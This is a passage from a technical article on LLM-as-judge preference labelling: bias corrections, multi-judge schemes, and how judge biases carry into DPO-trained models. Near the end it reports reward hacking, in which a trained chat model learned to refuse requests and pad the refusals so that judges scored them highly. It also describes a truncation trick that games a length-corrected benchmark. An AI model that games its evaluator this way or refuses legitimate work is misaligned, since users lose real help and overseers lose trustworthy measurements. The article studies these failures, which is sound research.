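In a large round, more pairs are chosen before new labels update the reward predictor's estimates. If the predictor wrongly scores one model's answers as poor, a round of 1,000 may contain hundreds of pairs chosen because of that mistake. Many of the pairs may also provide the same information. Melikidze and colleagues used 64 prompts per round in every experiment, so their results don't show how much less effective a larger round would be.

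A prioritising method that needs immediate results pays the normal price and loses the 50 percent bulk discount. It therefore has to cut the number of labels by more than half to cost less than labelling random pairs in bulk. The one-sixth result would easily meet that threshold, but a 20 or 30 percent reduction in labels would not.

Ranking methods adapt more easily to large rounds. The knockouts for all 500 prompts can run in parallel, so a 20-model tournament needs only five bulk jobs. The sequential test for two models can also use labels in batches of 50. Its error guarantee still holds, and batching wastes at most 49 labels per comparison, out of a total of about 150 when the win rate is 60 percent. The sorting algorithm can start with ten separate pairings, which fit into the same job.

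For training data, a sensible compromise is to label a large random sample of pairs in the first round, since there are no labels to learn from yet, and then prioritise which pairs to label in a handful of later rounds.

### Correcting for the choice of pairs

A prioritised sample no longer represents the full dataset. Suppose model A wins 70 percent of comparisons on coding prompts and 50 percent on all others, and coding prompts make up 20 percent of the dataset. A's win rate over the full dataset is 54 percent. If a selection method rates coding prompts as more informative and draws half its sample from them, the unweighted win rate in that sample is 60 percent.

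As with selective audits, the buyer can correct this by recording each prompt's chance of selection and weighting the labels accordingly. Coding prompts make up 20 percent of the dataset but half of the sample, so each coding label gets a weight of 0.4 (0.2/0.5) and each other label gets a weight of 1.6 (0.8/0.5). The weighted average is 54 percent again. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues build such weights into the scores in their test. Unequal weights make the estimate less precise, and here 10,000 labels give only as much precision as about 7,400 equally weighted ones.

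This correction doesn't work with DeltaUCB, which always picks the same two answers for a given set of estimates, so the other pairs have no chance of selection. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this problem by mixing some ordinary random sampling into every choice of prompt.

A separate random subset is simpler and works with any selection rule. If a buyer can label 10,000 pairs and chooses 1,000 of them at random, those 1,000 alone give an overall win rate with a standard error of about 1.6 points. They are also the right pairs to have people label when measuring how often the judge agrees with them. Almost any judge will agree with people on pairs that a rule picked for their large gaps, so agreement on those pairs is a poor guide to how the judge performs on the rest of the dataset.

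## Removing bias from labels already collected

Reweighting can correct for uneven sampling of pairs because the buyer knows each pair's chance of selection. A judge's biases are harder to correct because a label records only which answer won. A correction has to separate the effect of quality from the effect of everything else in the prompt. The labels contain enough information to do this for position, but usually not for length or style.

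### Position

If the judge would change its verdict on 20 percent of pairs when the answers swap places, judging each pair once in random order makes 20,000 of the example's 100,000 labels effectively random. The buyer can't tell which labels these are. Judging both orders turns these pairs into ties, but doubles the cost.

Recording a tie when the two orders disagree doesn't always improve the data. Soumik found that judging both orders raised agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 points on 400 MT-bench pairs, depending on the judge, but lowered it by 1.5 to 11.1 points on 200 LLMBar pairs. People called 24 percent of the MT-bench pairs a tie, so an extra tie there is often right. In LLMBar one answer is always better, so a tie is always wrong, whereas a single call gets about half of the pairs with order-dependent verdicts right by chance. GPT-4o's agreement on LLMBar fell by 11.1 points,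 about what we would expect if its verdict depended on the order in 22 percent of pairs.

Ranking models doesn't require the second call, because a regression can estimate the position bias. It adds one term to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that the first answer wins = strength of its model − strength of the other model + position term

Suppose model X wins 80 percent of its comparisons with model Y when its answers come first, and 40 percent when they come second. The log-odds that the first answer wins are then ln(80/20), or 1.39, when X is first and ln(60/40), or 0.41, when Y is first. X's lead is added to the position term in the first figure and subtracted from it in the second. The position term is therefore the average of the two figures, 0.90, and X's lead is half the difference, 0.49. Without position bias, X would win 62 percent of the time, slightly more than the 60 percent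 found by averaging 80 and 40.

The labels for the two orders can come from different prompts, so one call per pair is enough if the order was random and recorded. The method corrects win rates but not individual labels, since it doesn't show which ones are wrong. It also assumes one position effect for the whole dataset. A judge's position preference can reverse between tasks, so fitting separate terms for, say, coding and creative writing would be safer.

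Correcting for position does not remove other biases. Xu and colleagues had judges compare answers built from true and false statements, and the biased judges identified 61 percent of the best answers on average. A majority vote over both orders left that figure unchanged, but correcting for elaboration raised it to 85 percent.

### Regression with a length term

The usual correction for length works much like the one for position. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied it to a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline. They fitted a regression with three parts:

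log-odds of beating the baseline = model term + length coefficient × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term

The tanh function levels off, so once one answer is much longer than the other, further length makes little difference. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length difference to zero and calculated the predicted win rate.

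Correcting for length made the benchmark much harder to game. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9 percent when the prompt asked it to be concise and 64.3 percent when the prompt asked for as much detail as possible. After the correction, the figures were 41.9 and 51.6 percent. An older GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places in the ranking. The correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking increased from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Arena voters also like longer answers, so the better match suggests that the judge favoured length even more than they did.

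Chatbot Arena applied the same idea to human votes when it introduced style control in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter? Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) describes a regression that includes answer length and the number of headers, bold passages and lists. Length is measured as the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Length had by far the largest effect. With all four features in the regression, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

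Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes style control for a rival leaderboard, and Arena has since developed a version for the emotional tone of answers. But a correction that suits one kind of data may not suit another. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), the site returned to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model for its search leaderboard in August 2025 because style had different effects there.

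### When every answer has its own quality

These regressions estimate one strength per model. They fail for a buyer who wants to know which individual answers are best, perhaps to keep only those, because that requires estimating a quality for each answer. Xu and colleagues prove that the comparisons then contain no information about how much of an answer's success comes from length.

Take an elaborated answer, E, and a plain one, P. The judge prefers E 62 percent of the time, which is an apparent lead of 0.5 on the Bradley–Terry scale. At least three explanations fit equally well:

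| Bonus for elaboration | Quality of E | Quality of P | E's apparent lead | E wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| +1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| −1 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 62% |

E is the better answer if the judge gives no bonus for elaboration, but if the bonus is 1, P is better and E wins only because of its elaboration. Asking the judge about this pair another thousand times would measure the 62 percent more precisely, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right.

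More answers don't help separate the judge's bonus for elaboration from quality either. If the estimated quality of every elaborated answer rises by any amount and the bonus falls by the same amount, every predicted verdict stays the same. Two elaborated answers rise equally, two plain answers don't change, and when an elaborated answer is compared with a plain one, the higher quality and the lower bonus cancel. Position bias doesn't have this problem because the same answer can appear in either position, whereas its length is fixed.

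Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of real verdicts. They fixed the bonus at different values and refitted the qualities each time. The fit was equally good for every value, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

A standard program will still print a single number for the bonus, because its penalty pulls all the estimates towards zero. If the penalty on the bonus is weak, the program subtracts the average apparent strength of the plain answers from that of the elaborated ones and treats the whole difference as bias, which amounts to assuming that elaborated answers are no better on average. Using the data to tune the penalty only replaces this assumption with another of the same kind.

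In the main experiment, quality and elaboration were uncorrelated by design, as the correction assumes, so it helped the biased judges a lot. In simulations, it helped less as the correlation rose, and began to do harm at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setup. On real news summaries with human scores, where longer summaries tended to be better, correcting for length reduced the share of the best summaries found from 52 to 43 percent. On Nectar, the share of the best responses found fell from 58 to 52 percent, but the reference there is GPT-4's own ranking, which favors detailed responses, so the correction may only have removed a preference that the reference shared.

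### When whole models compete

The proof doesn't apply to a leaderboard, because a model's answers vary in length from prompt to prompt. Suppose model A wins 70 percent of comparisons when its answer is longer and 50 percent when it is shorter. If it writes the longer answer 80 percent of the time, its raw win rate is 66 percent. A regression can estimate the effect of length from the difference between the two groups and predict that A would win about 60 percent at equal length.

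The labels do determine that estimate, but they don't show why A wins more often when its answers are longer. The judge may favour long answers, or A's answers may be longer on subjects where they are also better. In the second case, the correction removes wins that A deserved. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of a reasoning question where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and better. Dubois and colleagues likewise describe equal length as a simplifying assumption.

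An attack on their benchmark shows how badly the assumption can fail. Someone could cut most of a model's answers to a few characters and leave intact only the strong ones that are about as long as the baseline's. The model would then lose when its answers are short, and the regression would attribute those losses to length. Doing this to GPT-4's answers produced a corrected win rate of 25.9 percent, compared with a raw win rate of 3.7 percent. A penalty on the length coefficient reduced the corrected figure to 12.2 percent, still more than three times the raw one.

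For arena data, a sensible compromise is to publish the rankings both with and without the bias correction. If a model has the same rank in both, that rank doesn't depend on the assumption behind the correction. Models whose rank changes need a closer look.

### Two ways to get the missing information

A small set of anchor labels can show whether a correction helps. Xu and colleagues fit the labels with and without the length term, and use the corrected version only if it agrees with the anchors at least as well as the uncorrected one. They repeated the test 6,000 times for each number of anchors, across five judges and 60 sets of answers. They wrongly applied the correction twice with five anchor pairs and never with ten or more. Because they used only 60 sets of answers, the true error rate with ten or more could still be as high as 6 percent.

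The test is much better at blocking the correction when it would do harm than at applying it when it would help. With 40 anchor pairs, it switched the correction on in only 59 percent of the cases where it would have helped. The share of the best answers found was then 76 percent, compared with 61 percent without correction and 85 percent with the correction always on. Forty human labels would cost about $40, slightly more than using the small judge to label the whole example in both orders. Arena votes are noisier than the known answers in this experiment, so a buyer would probably need more than 40.

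The second remedy is to have the judge compare a plain and an elaborated version of the same content, so that quality cancels and only the bonus and the position term remain. If a judge with little position bias picks the elaborated version 73 percent of the time, averaged over both orders, its bonus for elaboration is about 1. Treating the two versions as equally good also lets the program estimate the bonus from all the other comparisons. Xu and colleagues tried this with four open models as judges. With only eight pieces of content, the best estimate of the bonus fit the verdicts about 50,000 times as well as the worst value within 1 of it. Without the paired versions, every value fit equally well.

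Arena rows don't come with paired versions, but a small model could expand 1,000 answers for about a dollar, and judging them would cost about the same. Interpreting the result is harder. Padding arguably makes an answer slightly worse, so even a bonus of zero could be too high. Real long answers also contain extra facts and examples, which a judge may not favor to the same degree as padding. The paired versions therefore measure one form of length bias very well, but a buyer still needs anchors to check that subtracting it improves the labels.

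### A larger model of bias

A more ambitious approach puts several biases into one regression. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) combines pairwise verdicts with marks out of ten in a model with terms for position, length, the judge's severity and its affinity for models from its own company. On MT-bench verdicts from GPT-4, the paper estimates an affinity term of 0.41, which would give an OpenAI model a 60 percent chance of beating an equally good rival. One standard deviation of extra length adds 0.16, which would give the longer answer a 54 percent chance of beating an equally good one. The corrected and uncorrected rankings differ on roughly a tenth of model pairs.

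The family term has the same problem as the elaboration bonus. With GPT-4 as the only judge, a model belongs to the judge's family either in every comparison or in none. Adding 0.41 to the ability of every OpenAI model and removing the family term would leave every predicted verdict unchanged. The division between favouritism and real ability therefore has to come from a penalty on large estimates. Katoch and colleagues give no confidence interval for the term. They also report, puzzlingly, that models related to the judge received the largest upward corrections, although removing favouritism should lower those models' scores.

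Using judges from several companies would help, because both related and unrelated judges would then label each model's responses. The regression could estimate how much more often a judge prefers responses from related models than the other judges do. Treating that difference as favouritism would still assume that the other judges' preferences are accurate.

The claim that this method needs fewer comparisons comes from simulations of 30 models in six tournament designs. The corrected model recovered the true ranking from fewer comparisons than raw win rates or average scores did, with the largest gains where models met very different opponents. Raw win rates are a weak baseline in those designs, since even an ordinary Bradley–Terry model accounts for the strength of opponents. The researchers also chose how ability and bias produced the simulated verdicts. If a real judge's preference for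 long answers partly reflects quality, fitting the same model would give a precise ranking of something other than quality. Katoch and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested at scale whether the corrected abilities measure what they are meant to.

### Several judges

Using several judges can reduce biases that they don't share, and it doesn't have to cost more. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) shuffles the prompts and then assigns the judges in rotation. With five judges, each labels 20,000 of the example's 100,000 pairs. If one judge is 4 points more generous to a model than the five-judge average, the other four judges' differences from that average must add up to 4 points in the harsh direction. These differences cancel because each judge labels the same number of pairs. Picking a judge at random for each prompt cancels them only roughly.

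In the test, five models answered the MT-bench questions and marked each other's answers out of ten. The reference was the whole panel's average mark, and every method made five judging calls per question. A single judge disagreed with the panel about which model was best in 51 percent of trials. That fell to 33 percent with random judges, 27 percent with all five judges marking the same answer, and 20 percent with the rotation. The rotation did better than having all five judges mark the same answer because it spread its calls over five different answers to each question.

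A judge that is generous to everyone distorts marks but not pairwise verdicts, because it raises both answers in a pair. A judge that favours one model still shifts that model's win rate, and rotating the judges should average this out as it does for marks. Both presentation orders of a pair should go to the same judge, because otherwise a disagreement could come from either the order or the judge. Rotation costs no more than using a single judge only if all the judges cost the same. Rotating one frontier judge with four small ones costs nearly 17 times as much as using a small judge alone.

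Equal shares give a poor judge as much influence as a good one. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, let the labels determine the weights. They average each judge's probabilities over both orders to remove position bias, then divide the gap in quality between two answers by a number specific to the judge:

P(X beats Y according to judge k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_X − s_Y)/σ_k))

When two answers differ in quality by 1, a judge with σ of 0.5 gives the better answer an 88 percent chance, while one with σ of 2 gives it 62 percent. The program estimates the qualities and the σ values together, so it gives more weight to judges whose probabilities closely follow the common ranking. This produced better rankings than both plain averaging and adjusting each judge's confidence with human labels. The σ values also matched an independent check of how often each judge's preferences were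 circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

A consistent judge can still be biased, though. A judge that always picked the longer answer would never contradict itself. If most of the jury also preferred longer answers, the program would rate that judge as reliable and one that ignored length as unreliable.

*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts each judge's verdicts to bring them closer to the consensus. Ten models answered 500 prompts and judged all the answers. A small neural network received the two answers in each comparison and the judge's own answer to the same prompt, and learned how much weight to give the verdict. On 100 new prompts, the spread between the judges' ratings fell by 63 percent, and their average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

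Averaging the ten judges' unadjusted ratings did better, with a correlation of 0.89, so the network is useful mainly to anyone who will later rely on a single judge. Zhang and colleagues also tried leaving out the judge's own answer. The judges then agreed with one another even more closely, but their correlation with people dropped to 0.51, below its starting value.

None of these methods can detect a bias that all the judges share, because all three use the judges' common view as the standard. In Soumik's measurements, the five judges' preferences for longer answers had different signs, so they partly cancelled and averaged 0.18, smaller than three of the five individual scores. Their preferences for markdown all had the same sign and averaged 0.53. Rotating among these judges would give much more style bias than using GPT-4o alone, which scored 0.10.

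### Calibrating the judge on human labels

Human labels can reveal the biases that judges share. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) uses them to correct the judge's confidence in each verdict, whereas prediction-powered inference corrects only the totals. If a judge is calibrated, people prefer the answer it favours in 80 percent of the cases where it is 80 percent confident. A judge can be calibrated on average but still be overconfident about long answers and underconfident about short ones. Multicalibration requires it to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups.

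Suppose the judge is about 80 percent confident in the longer answer in 200 anchor pairs, but people prefer that answer in only 130 of them. The method would lower the judge's confidence in such cases by 15 points. It then repeats this for the next group with a large error, such as answers from the judge's own model family, until the remaining errors are small. A label changes only if the correction moves the judge's confidence across 50 percent.

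The buyer doesn't have to name every bias in advance. The program uses a numerical representation of the text, along with the judge's confidence, and can correct any pattern of errors that the representation captures. It may miss other patterns, and the researchers prove that calibrating on the representation alone cannot guarantee their removal. Naming a group, such as pairs in which the first answer is longer, provides that guarantee for the group. The researchers report that the method reduced both named and unnamed biases on five preference datasets and improved the judge's predictions.

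The guarantee is weaker for small groups. With 500 anchor pairs, a group that makes up a tenth of the data has only 50 labels, so the standard error on its human preference rate is about 7 points, and larger once the group is split by confidence. A few hundred anchors will reveal only large biases. The method also defines bias as a departure from the human labels, so if arena voters favor bullet points, a multicalibrated judge will learn to favor them as much.

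### Better prompts for a cheap judge

When labels are cheap, replacing them may be easier than correcting them. Soumik compared a plain baseline prompt with eight other ways of prompting or combining judges. Four of these were judging both orders, adding a scoring guide, asking for step-by-step reasoning, and combining all three. The others were calling one model repeatedly, using judges from several model families, providing a reference answer, and using a fuller combination. The table shows each method's agreement with people on the 400 MT-bench pairs, counting ties as a separate label.

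| Judge | Plain prompt | Both orders | Scoring guide | Reasoning | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheaper of the two Gemini models, scored highest, at about $0.001 per label. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.5 points lower with the same method, at about $0.015 per label. That gap is well within the margin of error of about 5 points, which suggests that the small judge matched the larger one. At those rates, labelling the example's 100,000 pairs would cost about $100 with Flash and $1,500 with Claude.

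Flash probably improved partly because it called more ties. It called 4 percent of the pairs a tie with the plain prompt and 16 percent with the combination, while people called 24 percent. Claude must have improved for another reason, because its share of ties fell from 24 to 12 percent.

The result also depends on the data. On LLMBar's deliberately misleading pairs, reasoning alone was the best method for most judges and raised Claude's agreement from 74 to 87 percent. Flash reached at most 83 percent. The combination lowered Llama's agreement from 66.5 to 53.5 percent, partly because it produced ties, which were never correct on these pairs. A buyer should therefore test a prompt on anchor pairs that resemble the data to be labelled.

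Higher agreement didn't mean less bias. Reasoning reduced Claude's preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60, but the combination left both near their original scores. It also moved four of the five judges further towards longer answers. Flash's score on padded answers rose from 0.24 to 0.36 with the method that gave it the highest agreement in the study. With 50 pairs, a change of that size could be chance for any one judge, but there is no evidence here that the better agreement came from removing length bias.

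## Effects on the models trained with these labels

A model trained on these labels can learn any bias that remains in them. How much it learns depends more on whether the wrong labels err in the same direction than on how many there are.

### Random and consistent errors

For each labelled pair, DPO changes the model so as to reduce

loss = −ln σ(m)

m = β × [ln(π(W) / π₀(W)) − ln(π(L) / π₀(L))]

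W is the preferred answer and L is the rejected one. π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the same probability for its starting version. σ(m) is the Bradley–Terry formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−m)). The margin m grows as training makes W more likely relative to L, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting version. If one kind of answer wins a share p of its comparisons with another, the average loss is lowest when the margin between them is ln(p / (1 − p)).

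If the better of two answers gets 80 percent of the labels, its log-odds margin is 1.39. Flipping 20 percent of the labels at random reduces its share to 68 percent and its margin to 0.75, which is about half as large but still favors the better answer. Two equally good answers get 50 percent each with or without the flips, so the model learns no preference between them.

Suppose a judge compares a plain answer with an equally good one in bullet points and picks the bullet points 55 percent of the time. The margin in log-odds is only 0.20, but *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) shows that a bias of this size can multiply the trained model's odds of giving the favoured version by e^(margin/β). With β at 0.1, a common setting, that is a factor of about 7.4, so a model that used bullet points in half of such answers before training would use them in 88 percent afterwards.

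The same multiplication makes random errors fairly harmless. Even with a fifth of the labels flipped, the odds of the better answer over the worse one rise by a factor of about 1,900. These figures assume that training reaches the exact minimum of the loss, which it rarely does. A reward model trained on the biased labels would likewise score the bullet points 0.20 higher, and the chat model would then learn to use them to raise its score.

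### Flipping labels at random

Experiments that randomly flip preference labels mostly show modest drops in performance. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), DPO's preference accuracy fell from 63.6 percent with the original labels to 55.2 percent with 40 percent of them flipped. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), a model trained with 10 percent of labels flipped won 83.0 percent of its comparisons with PaLM 2-L, a Google model. With 30 percent flipped, it won 79.6 percent, still far above its 47.7 percent before DPO.

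Each increase in label noise does more damage as the labels approach pure noise. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reports that another 10 points of noise lowers win rate by less than 10 points when the noise rate is below 30 percent, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when the rate is above 40 percent. Training still helped at 45 percent noise and did harm only at 50 percent, where the labels contain no information. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) finds a similar pattern in theory. For a version of DPO adjusted to a known flip rate ε, the theoretical penalty from flipped labels is a factor of roughly 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.7 at 20 percent and 10 at 45 percent.

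A judge that was wrong at random on 15 or 20 percent of pairs would therefore be a usable labeller. Errors that consistently favour one kind of answer can do more harm. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF and measured how often it ranked test pairs correctly. Plain DPO scored 63.3 percent with the original labels and 62.3 percent with 10 percent of them flipped at random. When they instead chose the flips so that shorter answers won more often, flipping 10 percent reduced the score to 51.7 percent, barely better than guessing.

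The drop is surprisingly large for so few flips. HH-RLHF labels are hard to predict, so a small bias may have been enough to reverse a length preference that the model relied on. *Impact of Preference Noise* found that the type of noise made little difference, but the two results are compatible if none of its three types favoured a feature such as length.

### From biased labels to biased models

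Ferrara and colleagues introduced a bias of known size. They ended each answer in UltraFeedback with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race. They then simulated 60 annotators who, on average, favoured one gender and one race by about 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, so they chose the favoured name 73 percent of the time between equally good answers. The starting model used both kinds of name equally often, but after DPO it used the favoured kind with probability 0.96.

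The proposed remedy adds a bias term to the margin whenever only one of the two answers has the feature, so that the term can absorb the annotators' preference for it. This removed 81 to 95 percent of the shift in names. On MultiPref, where real annotators' labels had made the model's answers longer, it removed about half of the added length. As with the bonus for elaboration, the developer can't tell from the labels whether the feature deserves its advantage, and so has to decide how often the trained model should use it. By default, the method keeps the starting model's rate.

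Reward models can pick up the same kind of bias. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied four reward models trained on the same preference data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, answers with list formatting beat answers without it 65.5 percent of the time, and answers with jargon beat answers without it 54.4 percent of the time.

The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite answers to add length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness while keeping the rest similar, and asked people to judge 100 pairs for each feature. On average, the features correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. Structure caused the least disagreement because people liked it too.

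Adding training pairs in which the unwanted feature appears in the rejected answer reduced the reward models' disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 percent and hardly changed their RewardBench scores. Disagreement increased slightly for structure and flattery, which the reward models had not favoured more than people did before the pairs were added.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) examines how a reward model's bias affects chat models trained on its labels. After DPO on labels from an ordinary reward model, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 gave longer answers with more bold text and paragraph breaks. Labels from a corrected reward model changed the answers much less. The evidence for this comparison is a handful of printed examples, which show that the effect occurs but not how often.

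Correcting one bias may also shift the problem to others. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that a correction for length is most likely to affect flattery and expressed confidence. Ferrara and colleagues saw something similar with their signatures. When they corrected for only one of the two planted biases, the model kept the other and part of the corrected one.

### Correcting the loss with anchor labels

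Adding a few human labels to the training data does almost nothing about a consistent bias. If 100,000 judge labels favour bullet points 55 percent of the time, 500 unbiased human labels reduce that to 54.98 percent. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use the human labels to correct the loss instead, much as prediction-powered inference corrects a win rate:

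corrected loss = average loss with the judge's labels − average of (loss with judge label − loss with human label) on the anchor pairs

If the anchor answers came from different models than the rest, each anchor pair also needs a weight. Xia and colleagues report better results on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue than from simply mixing the labels, although models produced some of their "human" labels.

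Small biases would still be hard to remove this way. If only 100 of the 500 anchor pairs differ in formatting, the standard error on people's measured preference for bullet points is about 5 percentage points, as large as the bias in the example.

### Preference leakage

A biased judge can also make a trained model look better than it is. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens when the judge is related to the model that supplied the training data. The trained model picks up habits from that data, and the judge rewards them.

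In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. They then compared the fine-tuned models in pairs, using as judges the two models that had generated each pair's training data.

The leakage score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student over Gemini's in 60 percent of comparisons, while Gemini picks GPT-4o's student in 40 percent. The average is 50 percent, and GPT-4o's figure is 20 percent above that. Gemini's figure for its own student is also 20 percent above average, so the score is 20 percent. The table gives scores averaged over the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmarks.

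| Student | GPT-4o and Gemini | GPT-4o and Llama | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | −0.1% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 27.9% | 1.7% | 21.9% |

All four large scores involve Gemini. The score doesn't identify which judge is responsible, and it would be well above zero if Gemini favoured its own student and the other judge were neutral. GPT-4o and Llama may also have similar preferences.

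The 23.6 percent score is for students that copied a model's answers. Li and colleagues also tested students trained on preference labels, as a label buyer's model would be. A student wrote both answers to each prompt, GPT-4o or Gemini only chose between them, and the student trained on the choices with DPO. The score was 5.2 percent, so labels seem to pass on much less of a judge's style than its answers do. But many preference datasets also contain answers from the judge or related models, and a student can learn the style from those too.

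Using a different model from the same company helps only partly. When GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the training answers, the score was 8.9 percent with closely related models as judges and 2.8 percent with older related models.

The judges couldn't reliably identify their own students' answers, but a small classifier told the three students apart 82.4 percent of the time, so the training had left recognisable traits. Rewriting the answers to remove their style lowered one score from 17.5 to 9.0 percent, and removing their formatting lowered it nearly as much.

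### Training against a judge

In DPO on a fixed dataset, the judge labels every pair before training starts. In reinforcement learning, a judge can score new answers throughout training, which gives the model many chances to learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well different judges remain reliable in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*.

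They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference for quality and trained smaller Qwen 3 judges on its scores. Each judge then guided the training of three chat models, and the reference judge scored the results. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the reference beforehand, using Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

| Judge | Agreement | Chat models' final scores from the reference judge |
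|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with scoring guides | 89.7 | low |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | low |
| 8B, reasoning, no access to the reference's reasoning | 86.0 | low |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the reference's reasoning | 89.3 | high |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the reference's reasoning | 85.9 | high |

By the end of training, nearly all the chat models received close to the maximum score from the judge that trained them. For models trained with the first three judges, the reference's scores fell in the later stages of training, a pattern known as reward hacking. These three judges included the one with the highest agreement in the table. The judge with the lowest agreement produced chat models that received high scores from the reference.

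Those high ratings did not reflect real improvements either. The researchers read 100 answers from a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it had learned to refuse requests and add text that made the refusal look correct. The reference judge rated these answers highly, and so did GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred this small model to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 percent of the time, which placed it above Gemini 2.5.

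A developer who labels a fixed set of pairs once is much less exposed to this problem. It could return if the developer keeps labelling the trained model's new answers and training on them.

### Choosing a judge by agreement

Agreement on a fixed set of pairs does not fully predict how useful a judge is for training. Zhang and colleagues found a milder mismatch when they compared judges that gave pass-or-fail verdicts on each criterion with judges that gave ratings from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as judge, the ratings were less accurate in all four settings, but training on them produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons.

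The likely reason is that ratings produced fewer ties than pass-or-fail verdicts. In training, the model samples eight answers to each question and learns from the differences between their scores, so it learns nothing from a question if all eight scores are the same. With ratings, more of the questions were useful for training, even though the individual judgments were slightly worse.

Most of the gains were small, such as a rise from 0.158 to 0.164 on one medical test. With a weaker judge, ratings did better in only three of eight comparisons. The final grader was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model related to the judge, so leakage could have affected the results.

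A judge's agreement rate can also fall when it labels answers from newer models. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on answers from older models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. On maths problems, accuracy fell in all nine combinations of judge and training method, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Retraining the judges on newer answers helped in every case.

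Agreement is still useful for rejecting bad judges, since labels from a judge that often disagrees with people on easy pairs are unlikely to train a good model. To choose between the remaining candidates, a developer could have each one label the same 10,000 pairs, train a small model on each set of labels and compare the results. At the bulk prices used earlier, with reasoning and each pair judged in both orders, the labelling would cost about $280 for the frontier judge and $3.50 for the small one. Five hundred blind human comparisons of the two trained models would cost about $500 and give a win rate with a standard error of 2.2 points. A 2-point difference in agreement between judges is probably not worth much attention until such a trial confirms it.

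### Measuring real improvement

Judge labels can still improve models. Dubois and colleagues measured a gain with human raters after training on GPT-4's labels, and part of the gain that Melikidze and colleagues reported was on benchmarks other than AlpacaEval.

Larger gains often come from tests judged by a model. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, gave judges a high-quality reference answer. Models trained with these judges scored 20.2 points higher on AlpacaEval and 17.1 points higher on Arena-Hard than models trained with ordinary fine-tuning. The gains may well be real, but these scores can't confirm that, because both benchmarks also use model judges.

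A judge's bias can inflate a model's win rate when the same judge labels the training data and evaluates the result. Suppose a judge prefers bullet points to equally good plain text 73 percent of the time, and a model trained on its labels goes from using bullet points in half its answers to using them in all. Half of the comparisons with the starting version would then be between bullet points and plain text. The trained model would win 73 percent of those and 50 percent of the rest, or 61.5 percent overall, although its answers are no better.

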